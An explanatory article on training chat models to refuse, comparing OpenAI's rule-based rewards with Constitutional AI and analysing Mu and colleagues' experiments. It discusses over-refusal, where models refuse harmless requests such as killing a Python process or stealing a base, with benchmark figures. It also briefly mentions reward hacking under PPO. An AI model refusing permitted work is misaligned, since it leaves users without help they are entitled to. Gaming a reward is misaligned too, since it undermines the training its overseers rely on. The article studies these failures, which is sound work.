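# Rule-based rewards for refusal behavior, compared with constitution-guided AI feedback

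## How chat models are trained to refuse

Developers train chat models, which are language models trained to answer people's messages, to refuse some requests, such as those for malware or bomb-making instructions. This requires a written policy on what the model should refuse and how, and a way to turn that policy into a signal that changes the model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published another, rule-based rewards, in 2024. Both modify an older training procedure that relied on human judges, and both are hard to understand without knowing that procedure.

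### From predicting text to answering people

Training begins with pretraining, in which a neural network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. A training program adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the error. The resulting network continues whatever text it is given. It may well follow a question with four more questions, because web pages contain lists of questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described this as a mismatch of objectives, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Next-token prediction also does nothing to favor refusals, since the most likely continuation of a bomb-making manual, for example, is more of the manual.

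The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, or further training on example answers. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then continued training GPT-3, the company's pretrained model, on roughly 13,000 prompts. The model learns to imitate the answers, including any refusals. According to figures collected by Türkoğlu (2026) in *Large Language Models*, fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning after it together used less than 2% of the computation used for pretraining the largest model.

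Example answers show only what a good response looks like, not which of two flawed responses is worse. People can supply that information by comparing responses. According to *SuperHF* (2023), a paper on training from human feedback, comparisons often cost less at scale than good written answers.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues therefore showed their contractors between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. On these comparisons the team trained a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. For each pair, training minimizes

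$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the response the annotator preferred, *y_l* the other response, *r* the reward model's score, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula treats the gap between two scores as a prediction about the annotator. A gap of zero predicts an even split, a gap of one predicts that the annotator picks the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of two about 88%. Only gaps matter, so the scores have no fixed zero.

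A reward model is meant to extend human preferences to responses that no human has seen. *SuperHF* gives this as the reason to train one instead of simply fine-tuning on the preferred responses. But a reward model is limited by the consistency of the human choices it learns from. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on data from four-fifths of the contractors predicted the preferences of the remaining fifth about 70% of the time.

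In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes a response to a prompt, with no human-written answer to copy, and the reward model scores it. The model being trained is known as the policy model. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes its weights so that responses with better-than-expected scores become more likely and responses with worse scores become less likely. PPO makes these changes in small steps over many thousands of prompts, so that a few lucky scores cannot change the model too much. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy model's output drifts away from the output of the fine-tuned model it started as. Without the penalty, the policy model can drift toward odd responses that the reward model scores too highly, a failure known as reward hacking.

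The procedure worked well enough that later training followed its pattern. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. Türkoğlu describes one alternative, direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Rule-based rewards and Constitutional AI both still use reinforcement learning. The stages are still recognizable in 2026, though developers now work on safety in all of them. OpenAI, for example, attributed the better alignment of its model GPT-6 Astra to changes that ranged from the makeup of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

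### What can go wrong with a refusal

Ouyang and colleagues mostly postponed the question of refusals. During training, they told annotators to prioritize helpfulness even when a user asked for something harmful, and they left the harder design decisions to later work. A developer who wants a model to refuse has to make those decisions and write them down.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024), the OpenAI paper that introduced rule-based rewards, specifies refusal behavior in two documents. A content policy defines which requests count as unsafe, and a behavior policy assigns a response type to each kind of request. A request for malware calls for a hard refusal, which contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model can't comply. If someone expresses a wish to die or asks for methods of self-harm, the model should give a soft refusal, which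 first acknowledges the user's emotional state. The model should comply with all other requests, including those that merely touch on a dangerous subject, such as summarizing a news report about a crime.

The most obvious error under such a policy is to answer a request that the model should have refused. The opposite error, refusing a request that it should have answered, is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing over-refusal, gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process. The programmer wants to stop a running program, but the wording resembles a violent request. One of Mu and colleagues' models refused to discuss how to steal a base in baseball.

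It is tempting to think of the two errors as ends of one scale, so that a developer buys safety with over-refusal. Within a single training setup there is often such a trade. Across models it is much weaker. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 models with downloadable weights and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.03). Some of their results on one benchmark:

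| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

These models are small and well behind the best of 2026. The second column is also less reliable than the first, because the verdicts of the two language models that Al Hasan and Biswas used as judges matched closely on over-refusals but much less on unsafe answers. Still, Airavata's figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that frequent refusals at least make a model safe.

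Gaps in comparison data can cause over-refusal. Mu and colleagues first trained a model on human safety labels and found that it refused every harmless request in their test set. Annotators had labeled several responses to each prompt, but only a third of the harmless prompts had a low-ranked refusal among those responses. The reward model therefore scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers on harmless requests, so the policy model could refuse everything and lose very little reward. The safety labels made up 1% of the reward model's training data. The team added low-ranked refusals by hand and trained again.

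A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made only of harmful requests, so evaluators now guard against that. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless requests of the same kind, giving more weight to refusals. Developers report that over-refusal has become uncommon in their newest models. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely over-refuses benign requests.

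Some apparent refusals come from separate safeguards that developers place around a model, rather than from the reward. These safeguards can block a request or pass it to another model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 fell back to the older Claude Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in a general benchmark. A user may see little difference between a blocked request and a trained refusal, so an apparent refusal is not always evidence of how the model was trained.

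The choice between refusing and complying has become less stark since 2024. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that a yes-or-no boundary suits biology and cybersecurity badly, because a model can often answer a question safely in general terms even when the details would be dangerous. OpenAI adopted their approach, and its October 2026 system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, still has a section on safe completions. The 2024 experiments on rule-based rewards therefore concern an older, simpler idea of refusal.

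Refusal style is a separate matter: how a refusal is worded, including its length, its tone, and whether it apologizes or explains itself. One of the prompts in Mu and colleagues' paper asks how to create a bomb. The terse and moralizing refusals below come from two of their models, and the explanatory one is an illustration:

- Terse: "Sorry, but I can't help you with that."
- Moralizing: "I apologize, but I cannot and do not want to provide information" about dangerous weapons, followed by an offer to help "with something that doesn't threaten people's safety and lives."
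- Explanatory: "I can't give instructions for building a bomb, because someone could use them to hurt people. I can explain how bomb disposal teams make a device safe."

All of these responses withhold the instructions, so a test that only counts refusals would score them the same. Mu and colleagues marked the terse one as ideal and the moralizing one as a "Bad Judgy Refusal." Their definition of a hard refusal would also count against the explanatory one, which adds content beyond the apology and the statement of inability, though another developer could reasonably prefer it. If a company doesn't choose a refusal style, its annotators will determine it.

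### How vague instructions enter a model

In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, annotators ranked responses to requests about self-harm, and some favored responses that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which is no help to a person in another country. Mu and colleagues attribute this to instructions that were not specific enough, so annotators relied on their own assumptions.

If annotators prefer responses that include the number, the reward model learns to score those responses higher, and PPO then makes the number more likely to appear in every conversation of that kind, wherever the user lives. The finished model would have a behavior that nobody at the company asked for. To remove it, the company has to notice it, rewrite the annotators' instructions, and pay for new labels.

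Mu and colleagues report only the annotators' preference and do not trace its effect on a particular trained model. Models can also pick up the habit of giving US numbers in other ways. In their examples, the model that gave a US number to a suicidal user had received no safety labels, so the number presumably came from pretraining or the general helpfulness data. The problem is also common in deployed chatbots, though its cause there is unknown. Researchers quoted in Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* sent chatbots a series of increasingly alarming messages, and most of the bots gave numbers intended for the United States. Scienceline, describing what appears to be the same study, reports that 29 chatbots were tested and that none of their responses met the researchers' standard for an adequate response.

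### Replacing annotators with a model

Developers looked for alternatives to human annotators mainly because human feedback was expensive and slow to collect. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* calls human feedback inefficient for routine, repetitive judgments and notes that a change in safety policy can make existing labels obsolete. The alternative is AI feedback, in which a language model makes the judgments. It reads an instruction and one or more responses, then picks the better response or answers a question about a single one. When the policy changes, the developer edits the instruction and runs the model again.

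This does not get rid of vagueness. Mu and colleagues object that earlier AI feedback, especially Constitutional AI, relied on general guidelines such as "choose the response that is less harmful," which leave the judging model to decide what counts as harm. They were promoting a rival method, but the objection has merit because a language model given a loose instruction has to supply the missing details itself, as the annotators did with the hotline. Mu and colleagues also concede that reducing human supervision, as their own approach does, may let the judging model's biases pass into the trained model and grow stronger there.

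OpenAI and Anthropic turned written policies into reward in different ways. OpenAI's rule-based rewards split the policy into short yes-or-no statements about a response and added a weighted sum of a model's verdicts directly to the reward. (DeepSeek also used "rule-based rewards" for its R1-Zero model, but those check whether an answer is correct and in the right format.) Anthropic's 2022 method, Constitutional AI, has a model compare responses under a written principle, and trains a reward model on the comparisons. Mu and colleagues tested OpenAI's method against human labels and against a model with no safety data, but not against Constitutional AI, and no published experiment appears to train the same model both ways under matched conditions. Evidence on whether the two methods produce different models therefore has to come from each method separately, and neither company has answered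 that question directly.

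## The case for graded propositions: how OpenAI's method works

Mu and colleagues begin their case for rule-based rewards with a company's instructions to its annotators. For a request that the model should refuse, a short apology with a statement of inability might earn 7 points under simplified instructions, minus a point for each fault, such as judgmental language. Any response with disallowed content would get 1 point. Researchers have to make such instructions precise enough that different annotators give the same score. A language model can also apply instructions that precise, and can do so while another model is training.

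Mu and colleagues prefer this to Constitutional AI for three reasons. First, general principles leave too much to the judging model, including refusal style, since two refusals of the same request may be equally harmless. Second, they say language models judge narrow questions more accurately than broad ones. Third, turning rules into comparison data and then training a reward model on that data can lose some of the rules. The point about style is hard to dispute, but the claims about accuracy and lost rules are empirical, and the evidence for them is mixed.

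### Earlier rule-based systems

DeepMind had already split good behavior into rules for its chat model Sparrow. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." They gave a human rater one rule, asked the rater to try to get the model to break it, and then asked whether the model had done so. They trained a rule reward model on these labels. It takes a conversation and a rule and estimates the probability that the model broke the rule. Sparrow's reward in reinforcement learning was mainly the sum of a human preference score and the average score across all the rules, so every rule had the same weight. By Mu and colleagues' count, the approach needed more than 14,000 conversations annotated by people.

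OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes "rule-based reward models," in which GPT-4 judges responses. With no extra training, it reads a response and a multiple-choice rubric, then picks an option. The sample rubric has 18 options. Option A is a terse refusal, with an apology that starts with "I" and a statement that the model can't comply. The refusal must not contain "we," give reasons, or mention safety, laws or policies. Option B is for refusals that give reasons. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for answering safe ones. It computed weights for these rewards to "overcome undesired preferences" of the ordinary reward model.

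The 2024 method replaces the 2023 version's long multiple-choice question with separate yes-or-no questions, but both favor short, unexplained refusals. OpenAI treats them as one line of work and dates its use of rule-based rewards to the launch of GPT-4.

### Narrow questions and broad ones

Mu and colleagues found that models were better at answering specific questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, than at rating a response against a whole policy. They present this as an observation, not an experimental result. Glaese and colleagues, who developed Sparrow, ran an experiment in which raters judged the same conversations against specific harm rules and against one general rule forbidding harmful statements. Agreement between raters was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general rule, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is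 perfect.

The team also trained two classifiers to predict whether a conversation broke any rule. The classifier that considered one rule at a time reached 0.85 on a standard accuracy measure (AUC, where 0.5 is chance), and a general safety classifier reached 0.77. With half the training data, the scores were 0.81 and 0.69. These results favor narrow questions, but they come from human raters and specially trained classifiers, whereas Mu and colleagues prompt a language model. The team also trained the two classifiers differently, which may explain part of the gap.

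The same study found a drawback to using a list of narrow questions, which can catch only the harms its writers thought of. When raters tried to provoke harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that no specific rule covered.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, uses language models as judges. When the models scored answers along a few abstract dimensions, the correlation between different judges was 0.35. It rose to 0.82 when they used a fixed checklist for each question instead. But judges can agree and still be wrong, and the benchmark's developers had not yet compared them with human experts.

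*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives a statistical reason to expect more reliable scores from many small questions. If a grader's errors on the questions are random and independent, each with variance τ², the average over *M* equally weighted questions has an error variance of τ²/*M*. But errors that the questions share do not average out. A rule-based reward uses the same model to answer every question, so some of its errors are probably shared.

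There is also direct evidence against splitting. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) asked four language models to check whether reference material supported an answer, either by breaking the answer into separate claims or by applying one overall rubric. The overall rubric was more accurate for all four models on two datasets, by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points on one and 1.75 to 7 on the other. On a third dataset, splitting the answer was at least as accurate for every model. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), suggests that splitting can fail because a judge who looks at an answer piece by piece may not notice what the whole answer leaves out.

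Narrow questions probably work well for refusals, because refusals are short and a single sentence is usually enough to show whether one contains an apology or an insult. Judging whether a model has fully answered a harmless request is more like the tasks on which splitting failed, because the grader has to notice omissions. The grader in Mu and colleagues' experiments was least accurate on that proposition.

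Narrow questions may also make it clearer which quality earned the reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that a single overall verdict mixes all the criteria with hidden weights, so it doesn't show the training algorithm which criterion decided the result. Its method solves this by comparing responses on one criterion at a time. In OpenAI's method, the weights are explicit, so a developer can see why a response scored badly, but the reinforcement learning algorithm still receives only one total.

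### What comparison data can lose

Constitutional AI and ordinary human feedback both turn instructions into comparisons, which are then used to train a reward model. The reward model learns a rule only if the comparisons include enough examples of it, in the right proportions. As evidence, Mu and colleagues cite a model of their own that refused every harmless test request after training on data with three times as many positive examples of refusals as negative ones. With a rule-based reward, the grader scores each refusal the policy model produces during training, so refusing a harmless request immediately lowers the reward.

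This shows that distilling rules into comparisons can go wrong. It doesn't always, since a second model trained on the repaired data did not refuse everything. A developer could also generate a balanced set of comparisons automatically and train a reward model on it. Mu and colleagues generated such a set for another purpose, described below, but none of the training runs they list used it to train a reward model. Doing so would have shown how much detail distillation loses when the data is good.

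### From policies to propositions

The method starts from a content policy and a behavior policy, and Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people at a company have already agreed on both. For their experiments they wrote a simplified content policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. These four areas divide into nine categories, each with one response type. For example, a request for advice on wrongdoing calls for a hard refusal.

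The researchers then describe good and bad responses with 21 propositions. Each response type uses some of them, and the same proposition can count for or against a response depending on the type. For a hard refusal, 14 propositions determine how good the response is:

| Status in a hard refusal | Propositions |
|---|---|
| Required | Contains a short apology; states inability to comply; adds nothing further |
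| Undesired | Claims human feelings or experiences; encourages professional help; refers to a policy, law or ethical code; asks for more information |
| Unacceptable | Is judgmental, threatening or insulting; uses the third person ("We don't agree with you"); fully complies |
| Illogical | Does not follow from the conversation |
| Disallowed | Contains unsafe content |

Soft refusals must encourage the user to seek professional help, which counts as a fault in a hard refusal. But soft refusals should leave out links and similar resources, so a response with a US hotline number, which some annotators had favored, scores below an otherwise good response without one.

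Each response falls into one of five classes, depending on which combination of propositions is true of it. An "ideal" response has everything the policy requires and no faults. A "minimum acceptable style" response behaves correctly but has stylistic flaws. An "unacceptable" response behaves wrongly, though it makes sense and contains nothing disallowed. The last two classes are "illogical" and "disallowed."

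### How the grader answers

For each proposition, the researchers write a prompt that contains the relevant policy, a few examples, and an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no." The grader is a fixed language model, so its weights do not change while the policy model trains. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the method uses these probabilities in place of a single written answer. A natural estimate of the chance that a proposition is true is

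$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

This keeps more information than a bare verdict, since a borderline insult can score 0.5.

Mu and colleagues used a grader they had fine-tuned only to be helpful, with no safety training, because it labeled disallowed content more precisely.

To tune the prompts, the researchers generated a small set of conversations and labeled by hand whether each proposition was true of the final response. The set had 518 labeled responses: 268 for requests that call for compliance, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft refusals. They ran the grader on the set, looked at its mistakes, rewrote the prompts and repeated the process. Average accuracy was 93.6% for the largest grader, which is comparable in size to GPT-4, and 43.8% for the smallest, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

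These averages hide large differences between propositions. The largest grader was right 98.3% of the time about whether a response stated an inability to comply, 91.2% about judgmental language and 82.9% about full compliance. It scored 99.6% on threatening language, but a grader that always answered "no" would probably have scored about 97%. The smallest grader scored 2.9% on that proposition, probably by answering "yes" almost every time, which would mean that about 97% of the responses contained no threats. The researchers measured accuracy on the set they had used for tuning, so the grader may do somewhat worse on new responses.

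The reward uses the grader's probabilities as features, along with the probability of each of the five classes. To get the class probabilities, the method multiplies the probabilities of the propositions relevant to each class, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The reward has 20 features when a request calls for a hard refusal: the 14 propositions in the table, partial compliance and the five classes. It has 23 when the request calls for a soft refusal and 18 when it calls for compliance.

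### Fitting the weights

The reward for a response *c* to a prompt *p* is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p, c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p, c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p, c)$$

where *R_rm* is the score from the helpful-only reward model, *φ_i* is one of the *N* features and *w_i* is its weight. The sum on the right is the rule-based reward. A positive weight rewards a feature, and a negative weight penalizes it.

To choose the weights, Mu and colleagues needed responses whose order from best to worst was known. They took about 6,700 prompts and had a helpful-only model write four responses to each. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, the four might be a perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and an answer with the disallowed content. The grader, along with a moderation model and other filters, checked each response for the intended traits, and the model tried again when a response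 lacked them. The ideal responses also served as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

The policy says which response in each pair is better. Fitting then minimizes a hinge loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

The loss is zero if the better response leads by at least 1, and otherwise it is 1 minus the lead. There are so few weights that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop.

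The reward model's score is part of both totals, so the fitted weights depend on which reward model is used. The rules need large weights if the reward model scores compliance with harmful requests far above refusal, but small weights are enough if it already scores refusals higher. A developer who replaces the reward model should therefore fit the weights again. OpenAI says it aims to enforce the safety preferences without affecting the final score more than necessary, which lets the reward model's score still reflect qualities such as writing style.

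Before any reinforcement learning, the team tested the combined reward on held-out comparisons. With the largest grader, a flawed response outscored the ideal one in 0.28% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.51% for soft refusals and 1.52% for compliance. These low rates show that the reward captures the rules, but they are weaker evidence that it will work well on real responses, because the team built the flawed responses from the same list of faults that the grader tests for and used the grader to check them. If the grader misapplies a proposition, the error can affect both the data and the features, and only the 518 human-labeled responses would reveal it.

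Mu and colleagues then trained the policy model with PPO on the combined reward. The rules depend on which type of response a prompt calls for, so they automatically labeled each training prompt with a response type. Human labels matched 85% of the automatic "comply" labels, 90% of the hard-refusal labels and 96% of the soft-refusal labels. When the automatic label is wrong, the rules reward the wrong behavior, even if the grader is accurate. For example, giving a harmless request a hard-refusal label trains the model to over-refuse.

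If the policy changes, the developer edits the propositions or their classes, adjusts the grader's prompts and fits the weights again. An existing model still needs more training before its behavior changes. OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024) lets outsiders inspect the human labels and try the fitting step on example data. It does not include the grader or the reward model, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments with it alone.

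Rubric-based reinforcement learning now uses similar rewards well beyond refusals. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which every prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, a model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted share of good marks is the entire reward. OpenAI's method instead has one list for each response type, keeps the grader's uncertainty, learns the weights from ranked examples, and adds the result to an existing reward model's score.

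### Four answers to one request

An example from Anthropic's work shows how the pieces fit together. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used the request "Can you help me hack into my neighbor's wifi?" Under OpenAI's example policy, this is a request for advice on wrongdoing, so it calls for a hard refusal. Consider four responses:

- Terse: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."
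- Judgmental: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Only a dishonest person would ask."
- Explanatory: the revision printed in Bai and colleagues' paper, which a model wrote after criticizing its own harmful answer. It calls the hacking "an invasion of their privacy," advises strongly against it, and warns that it "may also land you in legal trouble."
- Compliant: an answer that names a tool and gives working steps for getting into the network.

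The table gives invented but plausible grader probabilities for the propositions that matter most. All the others are zero.

| Proposition | Terse | Judgmental | Explanatory | Compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| States inability to comply | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Adds further content | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Judgmental | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
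| Refers to policy, law or ethics | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Fully complies | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Disallowed content | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The explanatory response does badly on all three requirements. It doesn't apologize, it advises against the act without saying that the model can't help, and most of it is extra content that a hard refusal should leave out. It also mentions legal trouble, which is an undesired trait. It gets 0.50 for being judgmental because that trait is debatable here, since the response criticizes the request but not the person.

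A simplified version of the paper's calculation turns these probabilities into classes. It treats the grader's answers as independent and counts a response as unacceptable if it lacks a required element or has an unacceptable trait. For the terse refusal, the chance of meeting all three requirements is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 0.94. After allowing for the small chances of a fault, the probabilities are 0.92 for "ideal," 0.01 for "minimum acceptable style" and 0.07 for "unacceptable."

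Mu and colleagues tried both fitting the weights and setting them by hand. Their hand-set weights apply only to the classes: 1 for ideal, 1/3 for minimum acceptable style, −1/3 each for unacceptable and illogical, and −1 for disallowed. The terse refusal therefore scores 0.92 + 0.01/3 − 0.07/3, or about 0.90. The next table shows the results for all four responses, using invented scores from a helpful-only reward model that scores the compliant answer highest. The last two columns give the total reward with the hand-set weights and with those weights multiplied by five.

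| Response | Most likely class | Rule-based reward | Reward model (invented) | Total, weights × 1 | Total, weights × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | Ideal | 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| Judgmental | Unacceptable | −0.32 | 0.2 | −0.12 | −1.4 |
| Explanatory | Unacceptable | −0.33 | 1.0 | 0.67 | −0.7 |
| Compliant | Disallowed | −0.98 | 2.5 | 1.52 | −2.4 |

With the original weights, the compliant answer still has the highest total, even though the rules give it the lowest score. The hinge loss for the terse and compliant pair is 1 + 1.52 − 0.90 = 1.62, so fitting would strengthen the weights. Multiplying them by five puts the terse refusal first and the compliant answer last, with a lead of about 1 or more in every pair that the policy ranks. Real fitting adjusts each weight separately, but to reduce the same loss. Mu and colleagues tested the hand-set weights at their original strength,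 which they called "underoptimized," and at ten times that strength, which they called "overoptimized."

The rules score the explanatory response almost the same as the judgmental one, although many readers would find the explanatory one much more useful. Only the reward model separates them here, though fitted weights could too, since they apply to individual propositions as well as classes. A more lenient reading of the policy, in which a missing apology or statement of inability is just a flaw of style, would raise the explanatory response to 1/3 at most. The terse refusal would still score much higher, because OpenAI's policy defines a good hard refusal as one without an explanation. The same method could reward explanations if a developer wrote a different policy.

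### Two meanings of reward shaping

Researchers sometimes call this kind of added reward "reward shaping," though the term fits only in its loose sense.

Shaping began as a way to speed up learning by giving an agent extra rewards for progress, but badly chosen rewards can change what the agent learns. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal. If a designer adds 3 points for each step toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. The bicycle can then go back and forth forever, gaining a point each round trip, and never arrive. In a 1998 simulation, a learning agent with a similar reward rode in circles around its starting point.

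Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out how to avoid this. The designer assigns a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to every state *s*, and adds the following reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less; it equals 1 without discounting. The bicycle now loses on each step back what it gained on the step forward, so going in circles earns nothing extra. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a term never changes which behavior is best. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the problem, no other kind of added term can guarantee this. Strict reward shaping means adding a term of this form.

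For a chat model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Without discounting, the added rewards over a whole response are

$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

All the intermediate terms cancel. The potential of the final state is zero by convention, so only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. *TACO* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, also shows this in its proof. The starting state *s*₀ is the prompt alone, so every response to a given prompt receives the same added reward. Strict shaping may help a model learn faster, but it can't change which response scores highest.

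OpenAI's rule-based reward gives different amounts to different responses, from 0.90 to −0.98 in the wifi example, so that it can override the helpful-only reward model. It is shaping only in the loose sense of any change to a reward, a usage that *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) mentions but avoids. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that added rewards outside the strict form of shaping are not guaranteed to preserve the best behavior, and that even a one-time bonus can change which behavior an agent prefers. The guarantee would defeat the purpose here, because a strict shaping term would leave the compliant answer about the neighbor's wifi ranked first.

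## What OpenAI's experiments showed about refusals and their style

To test rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues trained three chat models that differed in their safety training:

- The helpful-only model had none. Its example answers, reward model and reinforcement learning prompts all concerned helpfulness.
- The human-data model also learned from annotators who had labeled similar safety prompts for several months. For each prompt, an annotator collected four responses, rated them from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal one. The ratings went into the reward model's training data, and the ideal responses served as examples for fine-tuning.
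- The RBR model learned from ideal responses that a language model had written. In reinforcement learning, it received the helpful-only reward model's score plus the rule-based reward.

The human-data and RBR models were trained on the same safety prompts in reinforcement learning. But they had different example answers as well as different rewards, so either could explain a difference in their behavior. Some smaller experiments, described below, partly separate the two effects.

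The team ran this comparison on models of two sizes. The large models were about the size of GPT-4 but were trained on a much narrower mix of data. The medium models used about 0.5% as much computing power. The published safety results come mainly from the large models, while the detailed results on refusal style come only from the medium ones.

Three scores matter here. The safety score is the share of responses without disallowed content. The usefulness score is the share of harmless requests that the model does not refuse, whether or not its answer is any good. The style score is the share of prompts calling for a hard refusal that get an ideal one. Mu and colleagues combine safety (*s*) and usefulness (*u*) into an F1 score:

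$$F_1 = \frac{2su}{s+u}$$

A model that refuses everything has a usefulness of zero, so its F1 is also zero. F1 ignores style.

### Safety and over-refusal

For the human evaluation, members of the research team read responses to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They judged that 283 prompts called for an answer and 70 for a hard refusal. The prompts came from XSTest, a public set of harmless questions with alarming wording, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The team also ran an automated evaluation on 1,338 prompts of its own, with the grader as judge. The large models scored as follows:

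| Model | Safety (human) | Usefulness (human) | F1 (human) | Safety (automated) | Usefulness (automated) | F1 (automated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 87.0% | 97.8% | 92.1 |
| Human data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.0% | 84.4% | 91.1 |
| RBR | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 94.0% | 95.0% | 94.4 |

In their abstract, Mu and colleagues compare the RBR model's score of 97.1 with the human-data model's 91.7, but they leave out the helpful-only model's 95.8. The RBR model leads the helpful-only model by 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 respectively, so the human evaluation does not clearly separate the RBR model from a model trained without safety data. The automated evaluation gives the RBR model a somewhat clearer lead.

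The safety score probably understates the benefit of the rules. The reported percentages and standard errors are consistent with 9 unsafe responses from the RBR model and 21 from the helpful-only model, out of 330 each. Only 70 prompts called for refusal, so the score seems to include harmless prompts, which rarely lead to unsafe answers. If all the unsafe responses were to the 70 harmful prompts, the helpful-only model gave unsafe responses to about 30% of them and the RBR model to about 13%.

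The WildChat results fit this reading. The team used OpenAI's moderation model to select 790 unsafe prompts, sampled five responses to each, and checked the responses with three automated tools, including Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta.

| Model | Safe by OpenAI's grader | Safe by OpenAI's moderation model | Safe by Llama Guard 2 | XSTest prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 69.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 99.5% |
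| Human data | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.5% |
| RBR | 96.0% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 99.5% |

Rule-based rewards (RBRs) made the model much safer than helpfulness training alone, but human data made it safer still in every test, whichever tool graded the responses. On WildChat prompts, the RBR model gave unsafe responses about four times as often as the human-data model according to Llama Guard 2, and more than 20 times as often according to OpenAI's own grader. OpenAI was therefore generous in calling the two methods' safety "comparable."

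The human-data model was safe but over-refused, to a degree that depended on the prompts. It refused about 9 of the 198 XSTest questions, but about 41 harmless prompts in the human evaluation, which included those same questions. Most of the other 32 or so were probably real user messages that the moderation model had flagged but the human evaluators thought deserved an answer. A test like XSTest may therefore miss much of the over-refusal users would encounter on sensitive subjects.

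Whether the RBR model was better overall depends on how much a developer values safety relative to usefulness. In the human evaluation, which produced the headline F1 scores, the human-data model was 2.7 points safer than the RBR model and 12.3 points less useful. A developer would have to value a point of safety about 4.5 times as much as a point of usefulness to prefer the human-data model. The results on WildChat and XSTest were less favorable to the RBR model. There, the human-data model was 3.8 points safer by OpenAI's grader and 4.0 points less useful, so even a slight preference for safety would favor it.

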